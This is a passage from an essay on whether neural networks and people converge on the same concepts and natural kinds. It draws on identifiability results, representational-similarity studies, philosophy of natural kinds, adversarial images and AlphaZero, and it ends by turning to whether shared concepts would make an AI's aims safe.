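However, the neighbours can change. Suppose a model represents a gold ring at *p* = (0, 0), a gold nugget at *q* = (1, 0) and a brass ring at *r* = (0, 1.5). The horizontal axis encodes shape and the vertical axis encodes metal. Let *A* double the horizontal coordinate and halve the vertical one. The output vectors change in the opposite way, so "nugget" goes from (3, 0) to (1.5, 0) and "brass" from (0, 2) to (0, 4).

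| Object | Original position | Rescaled position | Score for "nugget" in both | Score for "brass" in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold ring | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Gold nugget | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Brass ring | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.75) | 0 | 3 |

The gold ring is closest to the gold nugget in the original model, at a distance of 1, but closest to the brass ring in the rescaled model, at a distance of 0.75. If we infer concepts from nearest neighbours, the original model groups things by metal and the rescaled one groups them by shape, even though both models would give the same answer to any question.

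Ramidi and Scharp take the success of simple linear maps between separately learned spaces as a sign that the spaces are nearly isomorphic, that is, have nearly the same internal organisation. This inference holds if the map only rotates the space or stretches it equally in all directions, but *A* is also a linear map, and it gave the ring a different neighbour. Training may still favour one version over the other, as the noise in stochastic gradient descent does in Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, but then the training method determines the neighbours, rather than the predictions.

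### What equal predictions do settle

The freedom to rescale has limits. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that a large family of models for text, images and audio are identifiable up to a linear transformation, meaning that if two of them make the same predictions, multiplying by a matrix turns one model's representation into the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate the conditions. The two models must assign the same probability to every output for every input, and their vectors must spread out in every direction of the space. If all the output vectors lay along one line, for example, predictions would depend only on a representation's position along that line, and its other components could be anything. Language models have enough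 output vectors to spread out. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible outputs, while its representations have only a thousand or so dimensions.

The two models share a lot, because linear maps keep flat boundaries flat. A horizontal line separates gold from brass in both models, at height 0.75 in the original and 0.375 in the rescaled one. So if a researcher can read "gold" off one model with a linear formula, they can read it off the other with a different linear formula. The same is true of distinctions nobody would want, such as a diagonal boundary that adds a little shape to a little metal. The theorem shows that the same distinctions are possible in both models, but it doesn't determine which ones deserve to be called concepts.

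One way to choose is independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that when a representation is determined only up to a rotation, ICA can, under certain conditions, resolve that rotation, leaving little undetermined except the order and signs of the axes. ICA also worked in practice on existing pretrained models. For our rings and nuggets, ICA would find shape and metal if the two varied independently. In photographs they probably don't, since gold objects are more often rings than brass objects are, so the most independent directions might mix shape and metal.

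While these results compare one model with another, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, compare a model with the variables that produced its data. They prove that an ordinary classifier can recover these variables up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes that each object's true variables give it a position on a sphere, that the members of each class scatter around a central point in a particular bell-shaped pattern, and that different positions always produce different images. It also assumes that the classifier reaches the lowest possible error.

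The choice of classes hardly matters, provided there are enough of them, they are spread out, and their members scatter in the assumed way. For example, if gardeners sorted plants into many classes by the kind of nuisance they cause, a network trained on those labels could learn about leaf shape and height. A network can therefore learn natural variables from unnatural categories, so we shouldn't infer that a category is natural because training on it produced a good representation.

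In simulations that matched the assumptions, a linear formula recovered 99.8% of the variation in five true variables, but only 82.1% when there were twenty. With five variables, recovery fell to 65.5% when the members of each class lay very close to its centre. Tests on ordinary photographs were less direct, because nobody knows the true variables behind them. Reizinger and colleagues instead used factors that people had annotated, and could predict most of them from trained classifiers better than chance.

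The theorem is difficult for a realist to use as evidence because it assumes the point in dispute, that the world has a definite set of variables that generate images in this way. If it does, a good enough classifier will find them. Someone who doubts that nature comes with one set of variables can therefore accept the whole proof without giving up that doubt.

### Almost equal predictions

Two real models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can make arbitrarily close predictions even when no linear map relates their representations.

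Four labels arranged around a circle illustrate their construction. One model has the order gold, brass, dandelion, rose, and the other has gold, dandelion, brass, rose, so brass is next to gold in the first and opposite it in the second. In both models, the representation of a picture of gold points towards the output vector for "gold". If the output vectors are long, both models give "gold" a probability close to 1 and differ only in how they divide the remainder among the other labels. When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the output vectors from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear similarity of the models' representations stayed at about 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match.

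Two training runs of the same image classifier, with two-dimensional representations, gave a similar result. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other they lay between the cars and the horses. The two classifiers had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear similarity of their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions also differed substantially, with a divergence of about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can arrange classes differently, but the stronger claim, that models with almost the same predictions can do so, depends on the constructed example.

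Nielsen and colleagues also give a condition under which similar predictions guarantee similar representations. The models must agree on the logarithms of the probabilities, including those of very unlikely outputs. For the guarantee to apply, two models that are both sure a ring is gold must also agree on how much likelier it is to be brass than a dandelion. In a simple artificial task, wider networks came closer to meeting this condition and had more similar representations, as one would expect from Huh and colleagues' argument from capacity. The guarantee was too weak to support any conclusion about the image classifiers. It also covers only a network's final representation, and nobody has comparable theorems for the earlier layers.

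### Two ways to draw a skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared networks that give the same outputs. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position and returning the pixel's colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others with stochastic gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

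The networks produced practically the same outputs in very different ways. Each neuron has some activity at every pixel, so the researchers could display it as a picture, and they also tested the effect of changing single weights. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the skull in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one thing in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes things that ought to be separate. They suggest that large models may have the same fault, and that it may limit how well they generalise and learn.

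A model with a fractured representation of gold might recognise gold rings, gold coins and gold dust using a separate, unrelated mechanism for each. It could be as accurate on these cases as a model with a single state for gold, but fail to recognise gold leaf in a manuscript. If we judged the models only by their predictions on the first three cases, we would credit both with the concept of gold, even though the fractured model lacks it.

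The experiment differs greatly from today's large models. Each network had to produce only one picture, whereas Huh and colleagues expect convergence among networks that must perform many tasks. The Picbreeder networks also had an unusual history, because people had selected many earlier pictures before arriving at the skull. The comparison shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internal organisation, but it is still a hypothesis that large models are fractured.

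### Which relation, and which things?

Even if none of this were a problem and every capable model had the same kernel, we would learn little by concluding only that the world has the structure the kernel describes. Max Newman raised a similar objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. A structure is a pattern of relations, and in logic a relation can be any list of pairs. A model might treat two gold samples as alike and a dandelion as unlike both. We can also define a relation that holds between a teapot and the Moon but not between either of them and last Tuesday. Under that relation, these three things have the same structure as the gold samples and the dandelion. Any three things do, under some relation. So if we say only that the world has a certain structure, we say little more than how many things it contains.

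This objection doesn't apply to comparisons between models, because researchers specify both the inputs and the measure of similarity. Structure can then be quite informative. In one study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories of pictures to their names without any paired examples, using only the similarities within a vision model and within a language model. They got up to 100% of the matches right, although they started with a list of the ten names.

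The modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis also escapes Newman's objection, since it specifies a relation in the world: how often things occur together. On the strong reading, the kernel must match the relations that really organise the world. Realists usually reply to Newman by excluding artificial relations like the one between the teapot and the Moon, but they must then explain which relations are natural, and agreement between kernels doesn't settle that.

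Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction imposes the same requirement on properties. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Similarly, call a thing "gopper" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is gold, or if nobody does and it is copper. Everything that anyone has examined so far is gold if and only if it is gopper. Our evidence that gold doesn't tarnish is therefore equally good evidence that gopper doesn't tarnish. But if gopper doesn't tarnish, then copper that nobody examines before 2030 won't tarnish either.

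The invented word "gopper" applies to gold examined before 2030 and to copper otherwise, while "copold" applies to copper examined before 2030 and to gold otherwise. No amount of agreement on data from before 2030 can show that models have learned "gold" instead of "gopper". We expect them to have learned "gold" because it seems simpler, but Goodman replies that simplicity depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "gopper" and "copold" would define gold as whatever is gopper if examined before 2030 and copold if not, which is as complicated as our definition of gopper.

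A photograph of a copper pan doesn't record whether anyone examined the pan before 2030, so a network trained only on photographs can't use "gopper". This is a good reason to expect networks to agree with one another and with us, but it depends on our choice of inputs. In *Natural Kinds* (2023), Khalidi suspects that Goodman's puzzle has no satisfactory answer, and he thinks it more tractable to ask why familiar properties cluster in the world.

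### Fool's gold in a dim light

Fodor's disjunction problem arises even for a network that never uses "gopper". If a state is active for gold and also for pyrite (fool's gold) in dim light, we can't tell from this alone whether the response to pyrite is a mistake. Landau and Keren point out a further ambiguity. Gold causes the state through intermediate steps, including the light it reflects and the pattern this light makes on a sensor, so we need a reason to say the state is about the gold and not one of those steps.

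Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger models can look more alike by chance as practical support for the worry. The connection seems weak, because two models could agree perfectly after calibration and still both respond to pyrite in dim light.

Their remedy is to look at what a state is for. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view, a state has the content it does because evolution favoured creatures that used it in a certain way. The usual objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on this view his thoughts would be about nothing. Neural networks seem to be in the same position. On Shea's view, learning can also supply content, so Swampman's states could acquire it through experience and a network's states through training.

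Suppose a sorting machine sends a piece of metal to a furnace whenever a certain internal state is active. If the machine was trained with rewards for the gold that came out of the furnace, the state plausibly stands for gold, and its activation by pyrite is an error. If the rewards came from people who judged photographs by eye, the state may stand only for things that look like gold. Machines trained in these two ways could have the same kernel. Likewise, a robot that clears vegetable beds and one that collects medicinal herbs might both have a state for dandelions and nettles, but it would be odd to say that the herb collector's state stood for weeds.

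Landau and Keren recommend using mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's components interact to produce its outputs, to find out what function a state serves. Anyone claiming that two models share the concept of gold would then have to show that the models' states serve the same function as well as occur on the same occasions.

### From similarity to causes

If two models both have a concept of gold in this full sense, whether their agreement shows that gold is a natural kind depends on what natural kinds are.

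Willard Quine's discussion of kinds suggests that the members of a kind may simply be similar to one another. Khalidi objects that everything is similar to everything else in some respect, even if only in the way that some elements have English names beginning with "b". Quine himself thought that a science relies on similarity while it is immature. People are born with a rough sense of which things are alike, which natural selection has tuned to useful predictions, and a science gradually replaces it with something better. A kernel is a table of the similarities between a model's representations, and training tunes it much as natural selection tuned our sense of similarity. On Quine's view, agreement between models would show that they have acquired similar rough standards of similarity, which work for the predictions they have to make. For example, a vision model may sensibly place pyrite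 near gold because they look alike, even though a chemist would not group them together.

Richard Boyd proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties held together by a mechanism, though a member may lack some of the properties. A living cell fits this account well because its parts work together to keep it stable. Gold fits less well. Khalidi points out that nothing inside an electron resembles a mechanism, and he thinks it is a stretch to find one in an atom. Weeds fit better than one might expect. Digging kills slow-growing plants, so the plants that persist in vegetable beds tend to grow fast and seed early, and the gardener is part of the mechanism that maintains this cluster. But a rose bush in a potato field is also a weed, and it has none of these traits.

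For Boyd, agreement between models would be evidence that certain properties cluster in their data. It would not reveal what mechanism causes the clustering, and the cluster might come from the way people recorded the data, as with the association between sharks and swimmers. Boyd later put less weight on mechanisms and described kinds as categories that bring our inferential practices into line with causes in the world. He concluded that kinds depend partly on those practices. Models trained for similar practices should then arrive at similar kinds, though models trained for different ones need not.

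Khalidi keeps the causes and drops the mechanism. On his account, a kind corresponds to a property, or a few properties, that regularly cause many others. Having 79 protons helps explain gold's colour, its density and its resistance to tarnishing, given enough atoms and the right conditions. Being a weed has few effects beyond getting a plant pulled up. (Khalidi allows that some real kinds depend on minds, so he can't dismiss weeds merely because people decide which plants they are.)

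This account explains why kinds are useful for prediction. A category is projectible if learning that something belongs to it allows us to infer further properties. "Gold" is projectible, whereas knowing that an object has a mass of one kilogram tells us almost nothing else about it. If different models rely on a category and keep predicting well in new circumstances, that is fairly good evidence that the category is projectible. It is weaker evidence about causes, because a similarity kernel is symmetric. The kernel assigns the same similarity between gold and resistance to tarnishing in both directions, but the number of protons in gold affects its resistance to tarnishing, not the reverse. To find the causes, researchers would have to examine how models predict the results of interventions.

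Kinds can also cut across one another. In Khalidi's example, ice belongs with liquid water as a sample of water and with table salt as a solid. Both groupings support many predictions, and Khalidi counts both as real. But ice can have only one nearest neighbour in a given kernel. A model that puts it closest to liquid water and a model that puts it closest to salt may both be tracking natural kinds but weighting them differently, as in the example of the rings.

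Chakravartty (2011), in *Scientific Realism and Ontological Relativity*, argues that there is more than one mind-independent structure of kinds, and that realists should expect this. Biologists, for example, group organisms into species by their visible traits, ability to interbreed, ecological role or ancestry. These methods give different species, and each serves a legitimate scientific purpose. If this is right, a realist needn't worry when models fail to converge on a single way of classifying things, but also can't infer from convergence on one classification that it is the only correct one.

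### Categories that other agents would want

Franklin-Hall (2014), who rejects realism about kinds, gives the account closest to an argument from convergence. *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* starts from a problem for realists. We learn what the kinds are from the categories scientists use, but these depend on what scientists want to explain. If scientists had cared only about how materials behave in centrifuges, they might have classified substances by density and grouped gold with tungsten, which has almost the same density. They would have made excellent predictions about what interested them, so they would never have discovered a mistake that way. If nature has its own kinds, it looks like sheer luck that our interests led us to them.

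The argument also applies to neural networks. A model's training task corresponds to the scientists' interests, and success at that task does not reveal whether another task would have led to better categories. Models trained on the same task could therefore all succeed and agree on their categories, whether or not those categories match natural kinds.

Franklin-Hall proposes that natural kinds are the categories that serve us well and would also serve most "neighbouring agents", inquirers whose interests and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. She calls these categories bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to them. This happens partly because properties cluster. An inquirer who cares about electrical conductivity and another who cares about tarnishing will both find it useful to distinguish gold from iron. It also happens because some things play a part in many systems.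 Neurons, for example, help explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so inquirers with quite different questions about animals will need the category. "Weed" probably isn't a natural kind on this view, since few inquirers who didn't grow plants would have a use for it.

Franklin-Hall's view sounds much like Wentworth's hope that a wide range of learners will find the same natural latents. But Wentworth expects physics to settle which abstractions are natural, whereas Franklin-Hall thinks the answer depends partly on us. We decide how different from us an agent can be and still count as a neighbour, and the rule that natural kinds are bottlenecks is correct only because it fits our commitments. The resulting kinds are still fairly objective, though not completely, because the clusters exist whatever we think of them.

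On this account, agreement between models bears directly on whether gold is a natural kind, because engineers can build some of the neighbouring agents that philosophers would otherwise have to imagine. If a model that predicts conductivity, one that searches for ore and one that guides a polishing machine all learned a category for gold without human labels, that would be good evidence that gold is a bottleneck.

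Most of today's evidence comes from models that learn from people's records and do tasks that people chose. Franklin-Hall's test also depends on whether a category would serve an agent well, and an agent can have a category that doesn't. She mentions the constellations, which people could have drawn differently without making them less useful to navigators. Language models agree about which stars belong to Orion because they have read about Orion. Applying her test to gold would require showing that models do worse without the category, or that they form it without being given it.

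The strength of the evidence would also depend on how much the models differ from us. Three models that all handle metals for human purposes are fairly close neighbours. A learner trained only to predict what happens in centrifuges would be more distant, and it might predict perfectly while grouping gold with tungsten. Whether that would count against gold as a natural kind depends on whether such a learner is still our neighbour, and Franklin-Hall leaves that boundary to our intuition.

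## Whether more capable systems would keep human concepts

Franklin-Hall's centrifuge specialist would group gold with tungsten because of its narrow interests. A system could also drift away from human categories by becoming much better than people at tasks both perform. If all capable systems drifted in the same direction, their categories would converge while moving away from ours, and comparing models with one another would not reveal the growing difference from human categories.

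More capable systems might extend human concepts or replace them. If they extend them, they would find the same summaries that people use and add finer or more general ones, which fits Wentworth's view. If they replace them, they would pass through a human-like stage and then drop human concepts, as physicists dropped caloric. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* includes a conjectural chart by the AI researcher Chris Olah that fits the replacement forecast. In the chart, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat larger ones are harder because their concepts are confused. Models near human ability are easier again, and models beyond it are harder because their concepts are unfamiliar.

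### Mass, caloric and whales

An old concept can survive in a better theory as an approximation. Newton took an object's momentum to be its mass times its speed, *mv*. Einstein's formula is

*mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. The two differ by 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, by 15% at half of it, and by a factor of seven at 99% of it. Newtonian mass also adds up exactly, so two bricks have twice the mass of one. In Einstein's theory this is only roughly true, and a helium nucleus has about 0.75% less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately. But a physicist who knows all this can still tell a builder the mass of a pallet of bricks, and Newton would have given the same answer.

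Caloric did worse. A kilogram of water at 80 °C mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C settles at about 50 °C, as if a fixed amount of fluid had spread out evenly. But in 1798 Count Rumford reported that a blunt borer turning in a cannon gave off heat for as long as horses kept it moving, which no fixed stock of fluid could do. Modern physics has a quantity that behaves like caloric when warm and cold water mix, but none that does when there is friction.

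So a concept survives if the better account contains something that gives nearly the same answers in the cases people care about. Even then, a learner might be able to work out the old concept without using it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has the same limit. A concept can also survive with different boundaries. In 1818 a New York jury decided that whale oil was fish oil under an inspection law. A system with only the zoologist's concept of a fish would misapply that law.

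Any system that deals with people has a good reason to keep their concepts, because it needs them to predict what people will write and do. But it might not use those concepts for every task. A historian of chemistry can write about phlogiston without using the concept to predict how a log will burn. Similarly, a machine might keep the concept "dog" for conversation but use something else to sort photographs.

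*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that whether more capable systems would keep human concepts depends on the kind of concept. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Everyday perceptual concepts, such as dogs, tables and roundness, should last. We still pick out dogs much as the ancient Greeks did, and there may be no better way to do it. Theoretical concepts are much more likely to change, since people keep replacing their own. Physicists, for example, have replaced the Greeks' account of matter. A capable system may also need new concepts for activities that nobody has yet thought about, just as the inventors of chess needed the concept of a pawn.

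One reason to keep the old concepts is that they require less computation. Calculating a cannonball's path with quantum mechanics, for example, would take an absurd amount. The essay points out that the difference matters less for a more advanced system, and that a new concept can also make a hard problem solvable with little computation.

### Odd ones out

Psychologists often study how people group things by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Some triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, have no obvious answer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that people disagree so often that even the best possible predictor would match their choices only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

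In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two models and compared them with 12,340 people. The 1,854 everyday objects in the study form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the researchers used a sample of 4.7 million (0.44%). ChatGPT-3.5 received the names and descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers then looked for 66 numbers per object that would predict the choices. Two objects count as similar if they have high numbers in the same positions. Each position is a dimension, and most dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as "animal" or "food".

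ChatGPT and Gemini each had 66 dimensions, of which 31 and 42 respectively correlated above 0.4 with some human dimension. Dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things appeared only in people. The models had some narrower categories that people did not, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with about 4,442 words. Models that had learned only from text matched people on the features of a concept that don't involve the senses or movement, but not on the features that do.

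These gaps seem to reflect missing input more than better concepts. ChatGPT-3.5 received no pictures, and the model that received photographs had more in common with people. Both models were also far weaker than today's best systems. Du and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that models learn many human concepts from human records, but little evidence about whether stronger models would keep them.

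Testing whether more capable systems would keep human concepts requires comparing models of different ability. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 openly available language models with between 100 million and 42 billion weights. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 128 everyday objects. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map of the objects and measured how well it matched the human map after rotating and scaling it for the best fit.

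Larger models fitted the human map better, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and fit, and so did models trained on more text (0.33). This favours extension, at least for models of up to 42 billion weights. However, GPT-5.4 fitted less well than some of the open models, although it does much better on standard tests, and FastText fitted notably well, although it is far smaller than any of them.

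One strong model isn't enough to establish a decline. The best predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, the extra training that gets a language model to follow requests, and this may be more important. Once Studdiford and colleagues accounted for this and other features, the total number of weights explained no more of the variation in fit, although wider layers still predicted a better fit. Perhaps instruction tuning brings a model's concepts closer to ours, in which case the similarity depends partly on developers continuing to train for it. Or perhaps untuned models have the same concepts but are worse at answering the question.

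### The same labels for different reasons

The best classifiers now match or exceed people at labelling ImageNet photographs, so researchers can check whether networks' resemblance to biological vision peaks and then falls as accuracy improves. They usually record neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They then use a linear formula to predict the neurons' activity from the network's activity, as Raugel and colleagues did with brain scans.

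Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, tested how well 135 image-recognition networks predicted the activity of neurons in two monkeys. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to predict this activity less well. A small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted it as well as one with 84.9% accuracy.

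*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, on a public benchmark of neural recordings, more accurate networks matched monkeys' neural activity more closely only up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Networks at that level explained about half the variation in the neurons' activity, and more accurate ones explained less. In a larger collection of networks, 111 had reached human accuracy and four had surpassed it. One of those four, released in 2023, matched the monkeys no better than a network from 2019.

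Players of an online game called ClickMe highlighted the parts of a photograph that help identify the object in it. Linsley and colleagues compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The best-matching network captured about half the variation in what players highlighted, and the match dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which relied more on background textures and sometimes on watermarks.

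The strongest evidence that more capable systems would replace human concepts is that two classifiers can apply the label "dog" to the same photographs for different reasons. This evidence concerns everyday concepts, which *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects to last. One classifier might rely on a watermark, for example. But the watermark is a quirk of how people collected the photographs, not part of a better concept of a dog, and a network that relies on it should do worse on photographs from elsewhere.

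The recordings have limits too. In the 2023 experiments, each monkey saw only 14 images, and the researchers had placed the electrodes in areas that respond strongly to faces. Larger vision models matched the human brain scans that Raugel and colleagues used slightly better than smaller models did.

Training can also prevent the divergence. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks of different designs on ImageNet, adding a penalty when the pixels that drove a network's answer differed from the parts of the image that ClickMe players had highlighted. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks, and the method does not reduce accuracy. So a network can have both high accuracy and human-like vision, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce both.

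### A cloud becomes a mountain

The network that best matched the ClickMe players had been trained to be harder to fool with adversarial images, which are slightly altered pictures on which classifiers and people disagree. Such images test whether a network and a person still agree on images other than the photographs people normally take.

Suppose a network's score for "toaster" were a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph of an apple, with weights of average size 0.01. If an attacker moves every number by 0.004 of its full range in whichever direction raises the score, no single change is noticeable, but together they raise the score by about 6. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over such short distances they behave enough like one for the attack to work. The network confidently labels the photograph a toaster, although a person still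 sees an apple.

The network's concept of an apple therefore has different boundaries from ours, although the two agree on nearly all ordinary photographs. Any system that searches hard for things that fit one of its concepts is likely to find some that don't fit the corresponding human concept.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes what happened when Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan attacked the multi-resolution classifier they built in 2024. The attack changed images in ways that people can see make them look more like the target. It turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow, and it turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes.

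Later that year a group that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr disputed the claim that the classifier was robust. The classifier added random noise to the images and combined many answers, which made it hard for standard attacks to find changes that would fool it, but attacks designed for this classifier succeeded most of the time.

The readable attacks are still evidence that the classifier's concept of a mountain has much in common with ours. But if changes that people barely notice can also fool the classifier, it has not acquired our concept. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that human-like concepts of mountains and elephants depend on a design that treats different scales alike. The dispute weakens that conclusion, because this design alone did not produce the same boundaries as ours.

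### Dogs, fish and trucks

Vision models also differ from people in how they relate one concept to another. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that models often capture the similarities between breeds of dog but not the more abstract connection between dogs and fish, which are both animals but look very different. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

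They tried to correct this by training. First they adjusted a large vision model until it predicted people's odd-one-out choices almost as accurately as possible, given how often people disagree with each other. They then used this model to generate many simulated judgements about ImageNet photographs, and retrained other vision models to match them. To test the results, they collected new odd-one-out judgements from people for three types of triplet.

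| Photographs in the triplet | Models' accuracy before | Models' accuracy after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On both sides of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

(A model can score higher than the agreement among people because the correct answer is the majority's choice, which individuals often don't share.)

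The weakest model scored barely above the guessing rate of 33% on broadly different categories. This is consistent with the finding that capable models agree on which things are broadly alike. The models' high scores at category boundaries suggest that they can all separate dogs from trucks, but a model can do that without placing dogs closer to fish than to trucks.

After retraining, the models usually did better at other tasks. When they learned categories from a single labelled photograph of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that tend to mislead classifiers, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Human groupings thus seem to help vision models, which is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems would replace human concepts. But people also chose the categories in these tests, so a model that groups things as people do has an advantage.

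It is less clear that better models would arrive at these groupings without training on human judgements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more general system, did only about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models did before retraining. The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained also became much more similar to one another, but human judgements directly produced that convergence.

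*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 networks with macaques, children and adults in the United States, and the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. In each of three tasks, participants saw a sample and chose the picture that went with it. The tasks concerned similarity in appearance and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between things. As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices moved further from those of adults. However, the networks' internal representations shared structure with those of all the human groups.

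The researchers suggest that networks which fail to behave like people may resemble an earlier stage of human development or evolution. If so, more capable networks might behave more like adults, as extension predicts. But disagreement with adults doesn't by itself show whether a system is behind or ahead of them, since a beginner and a grandmaster may both reject the move an average chess player would choose.

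### What AlphaZero could teach

Chess is one of the few areas where AI systems clearly outperform people and we can check their answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Earlier work found human-like chess concepts in its network, as extension predicts, although people invented the game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, they searched for a direction in the network's internal activity that accounted for a choice of plan, using as few neurons as possible. They kept a concept only if it passed two tests:

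- It contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
- Another AI system with no prior knowledge of the concept could learn it and use it to do better at a task.

The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's best grandmasters. In one position, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn on the side where White is attacking. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and regroups its pieces on the other side. After studying examples of AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters found its move in more puzzles than before.

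This is encouraging because it suggests that a system can learn things that people don't yet know but can still understand. But Schut and colleagues had selected the concepts for being teachable, so we can't infer from the result what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The pupils were also exceptionally good. Many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, so the grandmasters already knew most of the parts. A concept with no familiar parts might be much harder to teach.

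A grandmaster might also find the right moves without being able to explain the concept behind them. That would be enough to play chess, but it would not make the concept human-compatible.

### Shared but unreadable

Even if every capable system arrived at the same new concept, people might not be able to understand it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Two models could converge on the same xeno-representation.

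Identifying a representation is different from interpreting it. Researchers may be able to locate a pattern of activity, predict when it will occur and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without knowing what it stands for. Agreement between models helps with identification, since a pattern that recurs in many models is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't help much with interpretation.

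Part of Pierucci and colleagues' case is mathematical. A network with *N* possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways of dividing those states into two groups, and an idealised network with infinitely many states has more such divisions than there are finite descriptions. But this is weak evidence for alien concepts, because almost all of the divisions are arbitrary and no network would use them. The counting argument also applies to the possible states of a human brain. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most divisions are not representations, and that it is an open empirical question whether trained models have any representations that people cannot understand.

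Their argument about method is more convincing. To find a concept in a network, researchers usually start with one they already have, such as refusal or deception, and collect labelled examples of it. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers often judge the patterns it finds by whether someone can give them a sensible name. So researchers may keep finding familiar concepts in language models partly because those are the concepts they look for.

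A defender of extension can reply that people can learn many concepts they don't yet have, as the grandmasters did. A xeno-representation would have to be a concept people can't be taught, not just a new one. Researchers could look for one among the AlphaZero concepts that failed the teachability test. Many of these may be noise, so researchers would first need to show that altering the pattern for a candidate concept reliably changes AlphaZero's play, and preferably that the same pattern appears in other strong chess networks. They could then try to teach the concept to grandmasters.

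## Whether shared concepts would make an AI's aims safe

Even if advanced systems keep human concepts, or form new ones that people can learn, their aims could still be unsafe. The shared concepts may not include what people value, training may fail to make a system act on what people value, or the system's version of it may stop matching the human one when the system searches hard for ways to satisfy it.

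### Goodness and the social primate

The case for a natural concept of goodness starts with what a language model has to predict, such as which characters a novelist will condemn and how a jury will decide. Similar judgements recur in millions of texts by different people, so a learner could pick up much of what people count as cruel from either of two large libraries with no books in common. This resembles the redundancy condition for a natural latent, which requires each part of the world to reveal the variable on its own.

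AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, suggests that niceness, property rights and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) might be natural abstractions. It considers particular moral outlooks, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, unlikely to be.

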